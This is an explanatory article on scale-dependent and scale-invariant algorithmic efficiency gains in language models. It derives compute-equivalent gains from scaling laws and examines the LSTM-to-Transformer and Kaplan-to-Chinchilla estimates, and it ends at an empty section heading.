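# Scale-dependent and scale-invariant algorithmic efficiency gains in language models

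## What it means for an efficiency gain to depend on scale

An algorithmic efficiency gain reduces the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance, without any change in hardware. It can come from a new network design, a better rule for adjusting the model as it learns, or cleaner training text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published results and estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Others have used that rate to calculate a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

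An efficiency gain is scale-invariant if it saves the same share of computation in a training run on a single graphics card as in one that fills a data centre. It is scale-dependent if the share changes with the size of the run. Most scale-dependent gains save more as the run grows, though a few save less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the historical saving was scale-dependent, so small laboratories never had access to most of it. Testing that claim requires measuring a gain at each size of run, which depends on a few ideas about how language models learn.

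### Pretraining, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model goes through a huge body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

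The loss measures how badly the model predicted a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. A loss of zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

No model reaches zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she was born in", for example, neither a reader nor a model can know which city comes next. The loss that would remain for even the best possible model is called the irreducible loss, written E. It should depend on the text and not on the method, and the evidence mostly supports this. Gundlach and colleagues fitted E separately for three model designs trained on the same web text and got values close to 1.9 each time, while fits by other groups on similar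 text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found a single value for two quite different designs trained on recorded speech. E is always estimated from a fitted curve, because nobody has trained a model good enough to reach it.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, changed one component at a time in models with 1.2 billion parameters. One change to the formula for weighing earlier words raised the loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but cut the average score on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning by 16 percentage points. Only changes to that part of the model produced mismatches that large, but they are a reason to interpret any gain measured in loss with some care.

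The compute of a training run, C, is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens uses roughly 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

### The scaling law

Loss falls with compute in a strikingly regular way. If developers divide each compute budget between model size and data so that the loss comes out as low as possible (a compute-optimal division), the results lie close to the curve

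L = E + A·C^(-a)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to a series of runs of different sizes. The fitted formula is called a scaling law. The term A·C^(-a) is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The scaling exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

The exponents are small, so reducing the loss through compute alone takes a lot of it. With a = 0.10, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 21%, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute. With a = 0.08, halving it takes nearly 5,800 times the compute, so a difference of 0.02 in the exponent changes the compute needed for each halving by almost a factor of six. On a graph of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the loss is a straight line sloping downwards, and the exponent is its steepness.

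### Deriving the gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method over an old one, the reference algorithm, is the number of times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) reaches the same loss as the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 3, the new method needs a third of the compute.

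Each method has its own scaling law, with constants A_old and a_old for one and A_new and a_new for the other. Setting the two losses equal gives

E + A_new·(C/f)^(-a_new) = E + A_old·C^(-a_old)

The irreducible loss cancels, as long as both methods train on the same text. Dividing by A_new and raising both sides to the power -1/a_new leaves

C/f = (A_new/A_old)^(1/a_new) · C^(a_old/a_new)

and solving for f gives

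f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_new) · C^(1 - a_old/a_new)

The gain depends on compute, C, through the last exponent, 1 - a_old/a_new. If the two methods have equal scaling exponents, this is zero and the gain is constant. If their scaling exponents differ, the gain is a power of C, which rises with compute when the new method has the larger exponent and falls when it has the smaller one. The derivation fails if the methods have different irreducible losses. It also fails where one method levels off, because there may be no amount of compute at which it matches the other, in which case the gain has no finite value.

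Most estimates of algorithmic progress have assumed equal exponents. Anson Ho, who produced the eight-month estimate with colleagues in 2024, later explained this assumption in an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. On a plot of capability against compute, a better method shifts the whole curve sideways by a fixed distance. If the curve also tilts, the distance between the old and new curves depends on where one measures it. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their model with varying exponents, which predicted held-out results about as well as the version they chose. The fixed exponent was therefore a reasonable modelling choice, but the historical data could barely be used to distinguish it from the alternatives, so whether exponents differ between methods remained an open question. Gundlach and colleagues tested this experimentally and report different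 exponents for at least one important pair of methods.

### An example, and whose compute to use

Suppose, as pure invention, that the old method has A = 40 and a = 0.08, and the new one A = 80 and a = 0.10. Exponents of about this size do occur in real language models. The formula becomes

f(C) = (40/80)^(1/0.10) · C^(1 - 0.08/0.10) = C^0.2 / 1,024

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The gain therefore grows from about 10 at 10^20 FLOP to about 100 at 10^25 FLOP, even though the two methods being compared stay the same.

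There is a catch in the phrase "at 10^20 FLOP". In f(C), C is the compute of the old method. One could just as well start from a run with the new method and ask how much compute the old one would have needed to match it. Call that gain g(C), with C now the new method's compute. The same algebra gives

g(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_old) · C^(a_new/a_old - 1)

which in the example is C^0.25 / 5,793. This version grows by 10^0.25, or about 1.8 times, for each tenfold rise.

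| Compute C (FLOP) | Gain if C is the old method's compute | Gain if C is the new method's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10^15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 10 | 17 |
| 10^25 | 98 | 307 |

Both columns are correct. The new method matches the loss of a 10^20 FLOP old-method run with a tenth of the compute. A 10^20 FLOP run of the new method reaches a lower loss, which the old method needs 17 times the compute to match. If the gain were constant, the two columns would be identical, which is probably why the ambiguity caused little trouble while people assumed constant gains.

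The literature uses both conventions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) brought the term into wide use for improvements made after pretraining. Its method is to train a model with compute C, add the improvement, and find the compute C' at which an unimproved model would do equally well. The gain is C'/C, which is g. Gundlach and colleagues build on that work but use f. The choice matters for "effective compute", a common quantity that Ho defines as the gain times the compute that developers used. Developers used that compute on the new method, so the right multiplier is g, and using f at 10^20 FLOP would understate the effective compute in the example by almost half. Anyone who reports a growing gain therefore has to state which method's compute it refers to, or give the loss at which the two methods are compared.

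### Four shapes

A constant gain is the easiest to handle because the two lines on the logarithmic graph are parallel, so a method that halves the compute needed for a tiny run also halves it for the largest. When a gain grows with scale, the new method's line is steeper. Experiments in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) showed something like both patterns when small models were trained for longer and longer. The optimizer Muon kept a roughly constant advantage over the standard AdamW, while the advantage of another optimizer, ADANA, kept growing. These runs lengthened training at a fixed model size, so they cover only one way compute can grow. A gain can also grow without any difference in exponents. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, whose benefit doesn't follow a simple power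 of C.

A shrinking gain is large at small scale and declines as scale increases. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cites a comparison of models between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters in which the advantage of matrix optimizers, the family that includes Muon, declined as the models grew. Muon's advantage stayed steady over longer training, however. Together, these results suggest that one method's gain can shrink with model size but stay constant with training length. The survey recommends a grid of tests over both model size and tokens per parameter.

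In the fourth shape, the new method is worse at small scales and better at large ones. The invented example crosses over at around 10^15 FLOP, below which the gain is less than one. Droppo and Elibol measured a real case in speech models, comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older network that reads its input one step at a time. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but its exponent was 0.167 against the Transformer's 0.197. Halving the reducible loss therefore took 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a Transformer, so the Transformer would overtake the LSTM if the trends held.

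Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so in practice a gain counts as crossing rather than growing only if the crossing point falls within the range of sizes that people train at.

### What a small test can miss

For someone who can do only small runs, the value of a result depends on the shape of the gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from August 2026, points out that a constant gain needs a test at only one scale, while a varying gain needs tests at many. But nobody knows the shape in advance. In a small test, a growing gain looks modest, perhaps too modest to beat a carefully tuned older method, a crossing gain looks like a failure, and a shrinking gain looks better than it will be at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't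 look good at large scale", as Ho recounts.

Repeating the small test more carefully doesn't help much, because it measures one option's lead at that size more precisely but not how the lead changes with scale. The order flips when the lead shrinks by more than its original size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares different numbers of repetitions of scarce training text. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million, 24 gave the lower loss by 0.139, in the units used above. Zhao and colleagues found a milder result going from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters. All nine changes that trained to completion at the larger size kept the direction of their effect. But the ranking among the seven promising ones did not hold at the larger size (the rank correlation was -0.27), and one of the two changes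 with a clear gain at 1.2 billion parameters made training collapse at 3 billion in all three attempts.

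## From LSTMs to Transformers

Most of the scale-dependent progress that Gundlach and colleagues describe comes from replacing the LSTM (long short-term memory) with the Transformer. The LSTM was the usual network for predicting text until 2017, and the Transformer displaced it within a few years. They argue that the Transformer's advantage was modest in small training runs and has kept growing as runs have grown. They base this on a very long extrapolation from a set of quite small experiments, so the details of both matter.

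### How the two designs read text

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its memory, from each token to the next. At every step, learned functions called gates set how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new token to add, and how much of the result to use for the next prediction. Everything the model retains from earlier tokens has to fit in this list.

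A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and takes the weighted sum of their lists. A second operation then transforms the result. The model can use a distant token directly, without carrying it through every step in between.

The LSTM might scale worse for two reasons. First, its memory grows slowly. By the parameter count in Droppo and Elibol, a layer with a memory of u numbers has about 8u² parameters, so quadrupling the parameters only doubles the memory. Second, it is harder to train, because the optimizer has to trace an error at one token back through every step to the earlier token that caused it, and the signal tends to fade or blow up on the way. The scaling experiments measure only how fast loss falls with compute, so they can't separate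 these explanations. The LSTM does have a computational advantage, because its work per token stays the same as the text gets longer, while attention's work per token grows.

### The experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs on C4, a public collection of web text. The first was a plain one-layer LSTM of the kind researchers used before the Transformer. The second, which they call the Modern Transformer, used today's standard components. The third, the Retro Transformer, replaced four of those components with older versions.

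They built each design at eight widths, from 32 to 256 numbers per token. The Transformers had one layer for every 16 units of width and ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs kept their single layer and ranged from 1.6 million to about 11 million. All models trained on sequences of 128 tokens, for a total of 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation. They chose the longer training deliberately, because every point along a run counts as a measurement. Running too long therefore does no harm, but stopping early could miss the best result for a model of that size.

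The learning rate, which controls the size of the optimizer's adjustments, is the most important setting in such comparisons. For each design, the authors tried five learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 at four or more model sizes, then searched a finer grid. They fitted a trend to the best values and used it to set the learning rate at every size. All three designs got the same amount of tuning. The whole project ran on eight Nvidia V100 graphics cards, introduced in 2017, and the scaling runs took about three days.

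The scaling exponents come from subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, keeping the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of compute, and fitting a power law to the points above 10^16 FLOP.

| Design | Scaling exponent | Extra compute that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |

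The two Transformers need similar amounts of compute to reach the same loss, and the LSTM needs far more. At a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with roughly 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needs 7.9 times the compute of the Modern Transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needs 29 times as much.

These gains fit the exponents well. When two methods reach the same reducible loss R, the scaling law makes the gain proportional to R^-(1/a_old - 1/a_new). With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the power is about -4.2. Going from a loss of 5.3 to 4.4 lowers R from 3.4 to 2.5, which should multiply the gain by 3.6, from 7.9 to 28.5.

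The fitted lines cross at around 10^13 FLOP, far below the training compute of any useful language model. In practice, then, the gain grows with scale without changing sign, whereas the gain in the speech experiments does change sign.

### Extending the lines to 2017 and 2023

A loss of 4.4 is still far too poor for a deployed model, so Gundlach and colleagues estimated the Transformer's practical gain by extending their lines to the compute of real training runs. For the runs of 2017, they get a gain of about 77 times. This is a little above the 60 times that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transition, and above the 20 to 50 times that Jack Sanderson and colleagues estimate for runs of about 10^19 FLOP. All three methods are rough, but it is mildly reassuring that their estimates are within a factor of four of one another.

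For 2023 they use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a figure from a trend line through notable models. The largest runs of that year used far more. At this point it becomes important whose compute the figure refers to. With the fitted constants, the gain of the Modern Transformer over the LSTM is

- about 370 times, if 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the LSTM's compute;
- about 3,600 times, if it is the Transformer's compute.

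The formulas for f and g imply that, at the same value of C, g is f raised to the power a_new/a_old. That power is 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, and 370^1.39 is about 3,700, which agrees to within rounding. A cruder check starts from the small runs, where the gain is 7.9 near 10^15 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or about 2.4, so seven such increases give about 4,100. The fitted constants have few digits, and changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.0005 shifts a result like this by 15% or more, so none of these results is reliable beyond one significant figure.

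The published gain for 2023, 352 times, matches the second of the two results above, although it looks like the first. It compares the LSTM with a weaker model, a Retro Transformer that also divides its compute between parameters and data by an older rule. That rule, named after the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, uses about 3.7 times more compute than necessary at this scale. With an ideal division, the Retro Transformer's gain would be 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. The Modern Transformer beats the Retro one by about 1.3 times in small runs. If the slight difference in their exponents is real, its lead grows to nearly 3 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which brings the total gain to about 3,600. If 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP were instead the LSTM's compute, even a Retro Transformer with an ideal division would show a gain of only about 220, which is below the published figure.

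The headline result is therefore an estimate of how much compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 Transformer. This is the right comparison for effective compute, but it requires the longer extrapolation. An LSTM would need nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer that used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

### What changed between versions

The numbers in circulation often differ from these because the authors revised them.

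| Gain over the LSTM | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Modern Transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Transformer at 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| Kaplan-rule Transformer at 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
| All innovations together, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

Forethought, Epoch AI, and the ICML 2026 abstract by Gundlach and colleagues all use first-version figures.

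The revision raised the measured gains but lowered the extrapolated ones, which happens when the LSTM's line starts further behind but is slightly steeper. The last row is the gain from the Transformer multiplied by the gains from everything else, and the second factor is about 9.6 in both versions. The estimate for all algorithmic progress up to 2023 therefore halved solely because the LSTM's line changed. It now falls short of the 22,000-fold saving it is meant to explain by a factor of between 6 and 7, up from about 3.

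### How much the extrapolation can bear

Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, calls it "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He notes that the runs in the first version stopped at about 10^18 FLOP for Transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs. He also spoke to Hans Gundlach, the lead author, and came away thinking that the project lacked the compute for larger runs.

The extrapolation for the LSTM arguably spans more than five orders of magnitude. The rule C ≈ 6ND puts the largest LSTM run at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and the fit uses only points above 10^16, so the exponent of 0.067 was fitted over well under a tenfold range of compute. Even the gain of 29 is probably partly extrapolated, since an LSTM would need roughly 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. If the 2023 figure refers to the Transformer's compute, the LSTM's fitted line has to hold for about nine orders of magnitude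 beyond the data.

Small errors in the slope then become large errors in the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% narrower or wider in their sensitivity analysis, the total for all innovations up to 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Holding the two lines in place near 2 × 10^15 FLOP and shifting the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065 in either direction, to 0.0735 or 0.0605, reproduces both ends almost exactly. Tomer Porian and colleagues found Transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 on similar web text, and the 2022 Chinchilla study found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. Much of that spread comes from the data and would affect both designs, so it overstates the uncertainty in the gap, but 0.0065 still looks like an ordinary error.

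The sign and rough importance of the effect still hold. If the other innovations keep their factor of 9.6, even the low-end combined gain of 485 leaves the Transformer with a gain of about 50 over the LSTM, more than all the others together. Forethought similarly argues that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, because it would be 100 times better instead of 1,000. The claim that the gain grew is much safer than any particular value for 2023.

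### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

The LSTM may also have done badly because it was poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers long considered SGD, a simple older optimizer, inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until later work nearly closed the gap by finding the right settings. They found very little literature on scaling LSTMs and concede that a thorough search for settings at every model size might improve the LSTM's scaling, but argue that this would take too much compute for much larger models. Their Transformer exponent agrees with that of Porian and colleagues, but this doesn't check their LSTM exponent.

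One of the paper's own results shows how much a single setting can matter. LSTMs were traditionally trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it doesn't memorize a small dataset. With plenty of fresh text, dropout hurts performance, and removing it lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted line, that drop is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, as much as the Transformer's entire gain at the smaller scale. This setting was found and fixed, but there might be others.

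A tuning mistake that hurts the LSTM by the same factor at every size would shift its line without changing the slope. The 7.9 and the 352 would both be too large, but the gain would still grow at the same rate. Poor tuning would undermine the claim of scale dependence only if it got worse as the model grew. This could happen if, for example, the trend in the best learning rate bends outside the range of sizes searched.

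A more specific concern is that the LSTM has only one layer. At a width of 224, the table that stores a list of numbers for each of the 50,257 possible tokens has about 11.3 million entries, while the recurrent layer that reads the text has only about 0.4 million parameters. The model also uses this table to score every possible next token, so scoring takes up well over 90% of its arithmetic. As the LSTM grew, most of the added parameters went into the table, whereas more than half of the largest Transformer's parameters are in its layers.

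The paper defends its use of one layer by reporting that two-layer LSTMs did noticeably worse at both the smallest and largest sizes. It also cites earlier work by Gábor Melis and colleagues, in which one layer did best at about 10 million parameters, and a rule from Droppo and Elibol's work on speech that an LSTM should have one layer for every 256 units of width. No LSTM in the experiment is wider than 256 units. This is a good defence of the measurements, but it doesn't cover the extrapolation. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, an LSTM would have about 10 billion parameters. With one layer, it would be about 33,000 units wide, whereas Droppo and Elibol's rule would call for about 27 layers. Nobody knows whether the exponent measured for one-layer LSTMs applies to a network that large.

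Two other settings bias the comparison in opposite directions. Training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens of each 128-token sequence, which limits what the LSTM can learn about longer connections. But a 128-token sequence contains few distant words. If the LSTM's main weakness is forgetting, short sequences hide much of it, and the Transformer's advantage on long documents would be larger than the experiment suggests. Short sequences also hide the LSTM's savings in computation, because attention over 128 tokens takes little compute. By the formulas in Droppo and Elibol, the part of the computation that depends on sequence length is under a tenth of the total for a Transformer layer 256 units wide.

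### Other recurrent networks

Droppo and Elibol's speech study is the closest thing to an independent replication, and its effect is smaller. They trained models to predict the next few slices of sound in voice commands from a 23,000-hour collection of recordings. Their LSTMs got deeper as they got wider and had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. The Transformer's exponent was again larger, but only 1.18 times the LSTM's, compared with 1.39 times for text. At the speech ratio, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by 1.5 instead of 2.4. Over seven such increases, this comes to a factor of 18 instead of about 500.

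If the text gain of 7.9 grew at the speech rate, it would reach about 140 at 2023 compute, rather than the 3,600 above. Speech and text are different tasks with different measures of loss, so this estimate is no better than the published one. But the gap between them shows how much of the text result might be due to that one-layer design. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

The comparison also uses the LSTM as it stood before 2018. Researchers including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, have since developed the xLSTM, a recurrent network with a redesigned memory. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a paper by the xLSTM's developers, compares it with Transformers in runs of about 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP, thousands of times larger than the LSTM runs above. At equal compute, the best xLSTMs did better than the best Transformers.

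They attribute the xLSTM's lead to its lower compute per parameter. When they plotted loss against model size, the compute-optimal models of both designs fell close to a single line, so models of the same size reached about the same loss. Both designs also trained on a similar number of tokens. But the recurrent operation needs less arithmetic than attention, so the xLSTM could have more parameters for the same compute budget.

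If this holds at larger scale, the old LSTM scaled badly because of its particular memory and layer structure, not because it read text step by step. The xLSTM has a different structure, designed with the benefit of several years of work on Transformers. This doesn't reduce the Transformer's historical gain, since nobody had an xLSTM in 2017, but it makes "LSTM to Transformer" harder to treat as a single innovation. Some of the 352 might belong to techniques for training large networks that researchers developed for Transformers and that recurrent networks could also have used.

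## From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data

Transformers also became more efficient when developers changed how they divided compute between model size and training data. The Kaplan rule, published in 2020, led them to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on, and the Chinchilla rule corrected this in 2022. The correction saves almost no compute in small runs but a lot in large ones.

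### Two rules for one budget

Under the approximation C = 6ND, developers with a given compute budget C can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. A model with too few parameters can't capture all the patterns in the text, while one trained on too few tokens doesn't get enough training to make use of its parameters. The best division lies somewhere between, and developers need a rule for how it changes as C grows.

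Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that, as training compute C increases, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training data D grows as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, nearly all of the largest models, from GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

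Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent relating the optimal number of parameters, N, to compute in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and training tokens should therefore each grow roughly 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

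"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different mix of training text, so not all of the difference comes from the division of compute.

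### The loss formula and its best division

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss that treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The Chinchilla loss formula is L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with fitted constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training.

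The best division for a budget C minimizes the sum of these two terms while the product ND stays fixed. Making N 1% larger then makes D 1% smaller, so at the minimum the gain from one change must equal the loss from the other:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the constants above, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. The reducible loss then falls as C^(-0.154), and a run that divides its compute optimally needs 5.4 × 10^19/(L - 1.69)^6.5 FLOP to reach a loss of L.

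### The gain from switching rules

Gundlach and colleagues use this formula to calculate the gain from switching. They assume that the Chinchilla formula is the true description of the loss, and that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly. After unit conversions, Kaplan's rule becomes

N = 3.6 × 10^-6 · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

Putting these into the loss formula gives a reducible loss of 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756. The gain, M(C), is the compute of the Kaplan-style run divided by the compute that a well-divided run needs to reach the same loss:

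M(C) = C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512 / (5.4 × 10^19)

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the Chinchilla data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and arrived at different constants (A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366), which they present as a correction of errors in the original fit. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with these constants.

| Compute C (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule (parameters; tokens) | Best division, original constants (parameters; tokens) | M(C) | M(C), corrected constants |
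|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million; 960 million | 10 million; 170 million | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10^19 | 270 million; 6.2 billion | 230 million; 7.3 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion; 12 billion | 640 million; 26 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion; 43 billion | 5.8 billion; 370 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion; 140 billion | 41 billion; 4.0 trillion | 18 | 7.8 |
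| 10^26 | 34 trillion; 480 billion | 330 billion; 50 trillion | 130 | 39 |

The corrected constants are probably more accurate. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they give a best division of about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, which agrees with the most direct of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The original constants give 64 tokens per parameter, far from the rule of thumb of 20.

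Here, C is the compute of the Kaplan-style run. If the well-divided run instead uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, then with the original constants a Kaplan-style run needs about 7 times as much compute to match it.

### Why the gain falls and then rises

The two rules agree at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Below that, Kaplan's rule makes the model too small and gives it too much text, so most of the loss comes from limited model size. As compute C grows, this part of the loss shrinks as C^(-0.248), faster than the C^(-0.154) for the best division, so the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule falls towards 1. Above the crossing, Kaplan's rule makes the model too large, and most of the loss comes from limited text. That part shrinks only as C^(-0.076), so the gain rises again.

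The Kaplan-style loss is a sum of two powers of C, so it has no single scaling exponent to compare with the Chinchilla exponent. It behaves like a single power only at very large scale, where nearly all the loss comes from limited text. There the gain grows as C^0.51, which matches the usual formula with exponents of 0.076 and 0.154. The gain approaches this power law slowly as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues offer a simple power law for budgets above roughly 10^23 FLOP, but at 10^24 FLOP it gives a gain of slightly under 10, while the full expression gives 18.

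Kaplan's rule wastes a larger share of compute at larger scale because its error in model size grows. If developers always made their models twice too large, they would waste the same share in every run. With the original constants, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 2 times too large at 10^20 FLOP, 9 times at 1.3 × 10^22, and 29 times at 10^24.

### How much developers really lost

The last two rows of the table assume that developers would have kept following Kaplan's rule, but they were unlikely to train a model with 34 trillion parameters on less than twice as much text as GPT-3. Forethought summarizes the change as a gain of about 10 times or more at frontier scale, which depends on the same assumption. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the division many developers actually used is unclear.

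Some models whose division of compute is known did not follow Kaplan's rule very closely. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the version of Kaplan's rule above, it would have had about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and switching to the Chinchilla rule would have given an 11-fold gain. It actually had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the Chinchilla formula gives a gain of only 3.0, or 1.6 with the corrected constants. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about 1.4 tokens per parameter, the gain is 3.6, or 1.7 with the corrected constants.

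Ho and colleagues independently estimated the gain as 1.75 times at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times at the scale of PaLM. They used Kaplan's loss function and judged that GPT-3 and PaLM roughly followed its recommendations, so they disagree with Gundlach and colleagues about what following Kaplan meant at this scale. But their estimates are close to the gains calculated from the real models. The switch probably reduced the compute needed for the largest models of 2020 to 2022 by a factor of 1.6 to 4. The gain still grows with scale, but far more slowly than M(C).

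### Why Kaplan's rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two rules to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so a model measured early had not yet benefited from the reduction. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's procedure, then corrected one feature at a time and measured the exponent for N after each change. They used two collections of web text and 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters.

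| Procedure | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The exponent in the first row is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text used for each parameter update), which lowered their figure to 0.73. Matching the schedule to each run hardly changed the exponent, and the last row reaches the Chinchilla value without a matched schedule.

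The largest correction concerns embeddings, the token tables that held most of the parameters in the LSTMs above. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of the parameter count N because models of different depths then fell on a single line in a plot of loss against size. That was reasonable for the plot, but the output layer also uses such a table, so their compute estimates missed roughly 10% of the arithmetic in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to need as little as a tenth of the compute they actually used, and at low compute budgets the best choice appeared to be a tiny model trained on an enormous amount of text.

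The warmup, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises from zero, had a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For a small model, this is more text than the whole run would use at the best division of compute. Small models performed badly until the warmup ended, so they seemed to need more text than they really did. The batch size, about 524,000 tokens, was also too large for small models, which would get only a few hundred updates at their best division.

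All three mistakes made small models seem to need more text than they did, and affected large models much less. Kaplan and colleagues were measuring how the best division of compute changes with scale, so errors concentrated in small models skewed the slope of the trend they fitted. Many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, while most of the models in the Chinchilla analysis had more than 500 million. Larger runs would have reduced all three errors, even if no one had noticed them.

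### What small experiments could show

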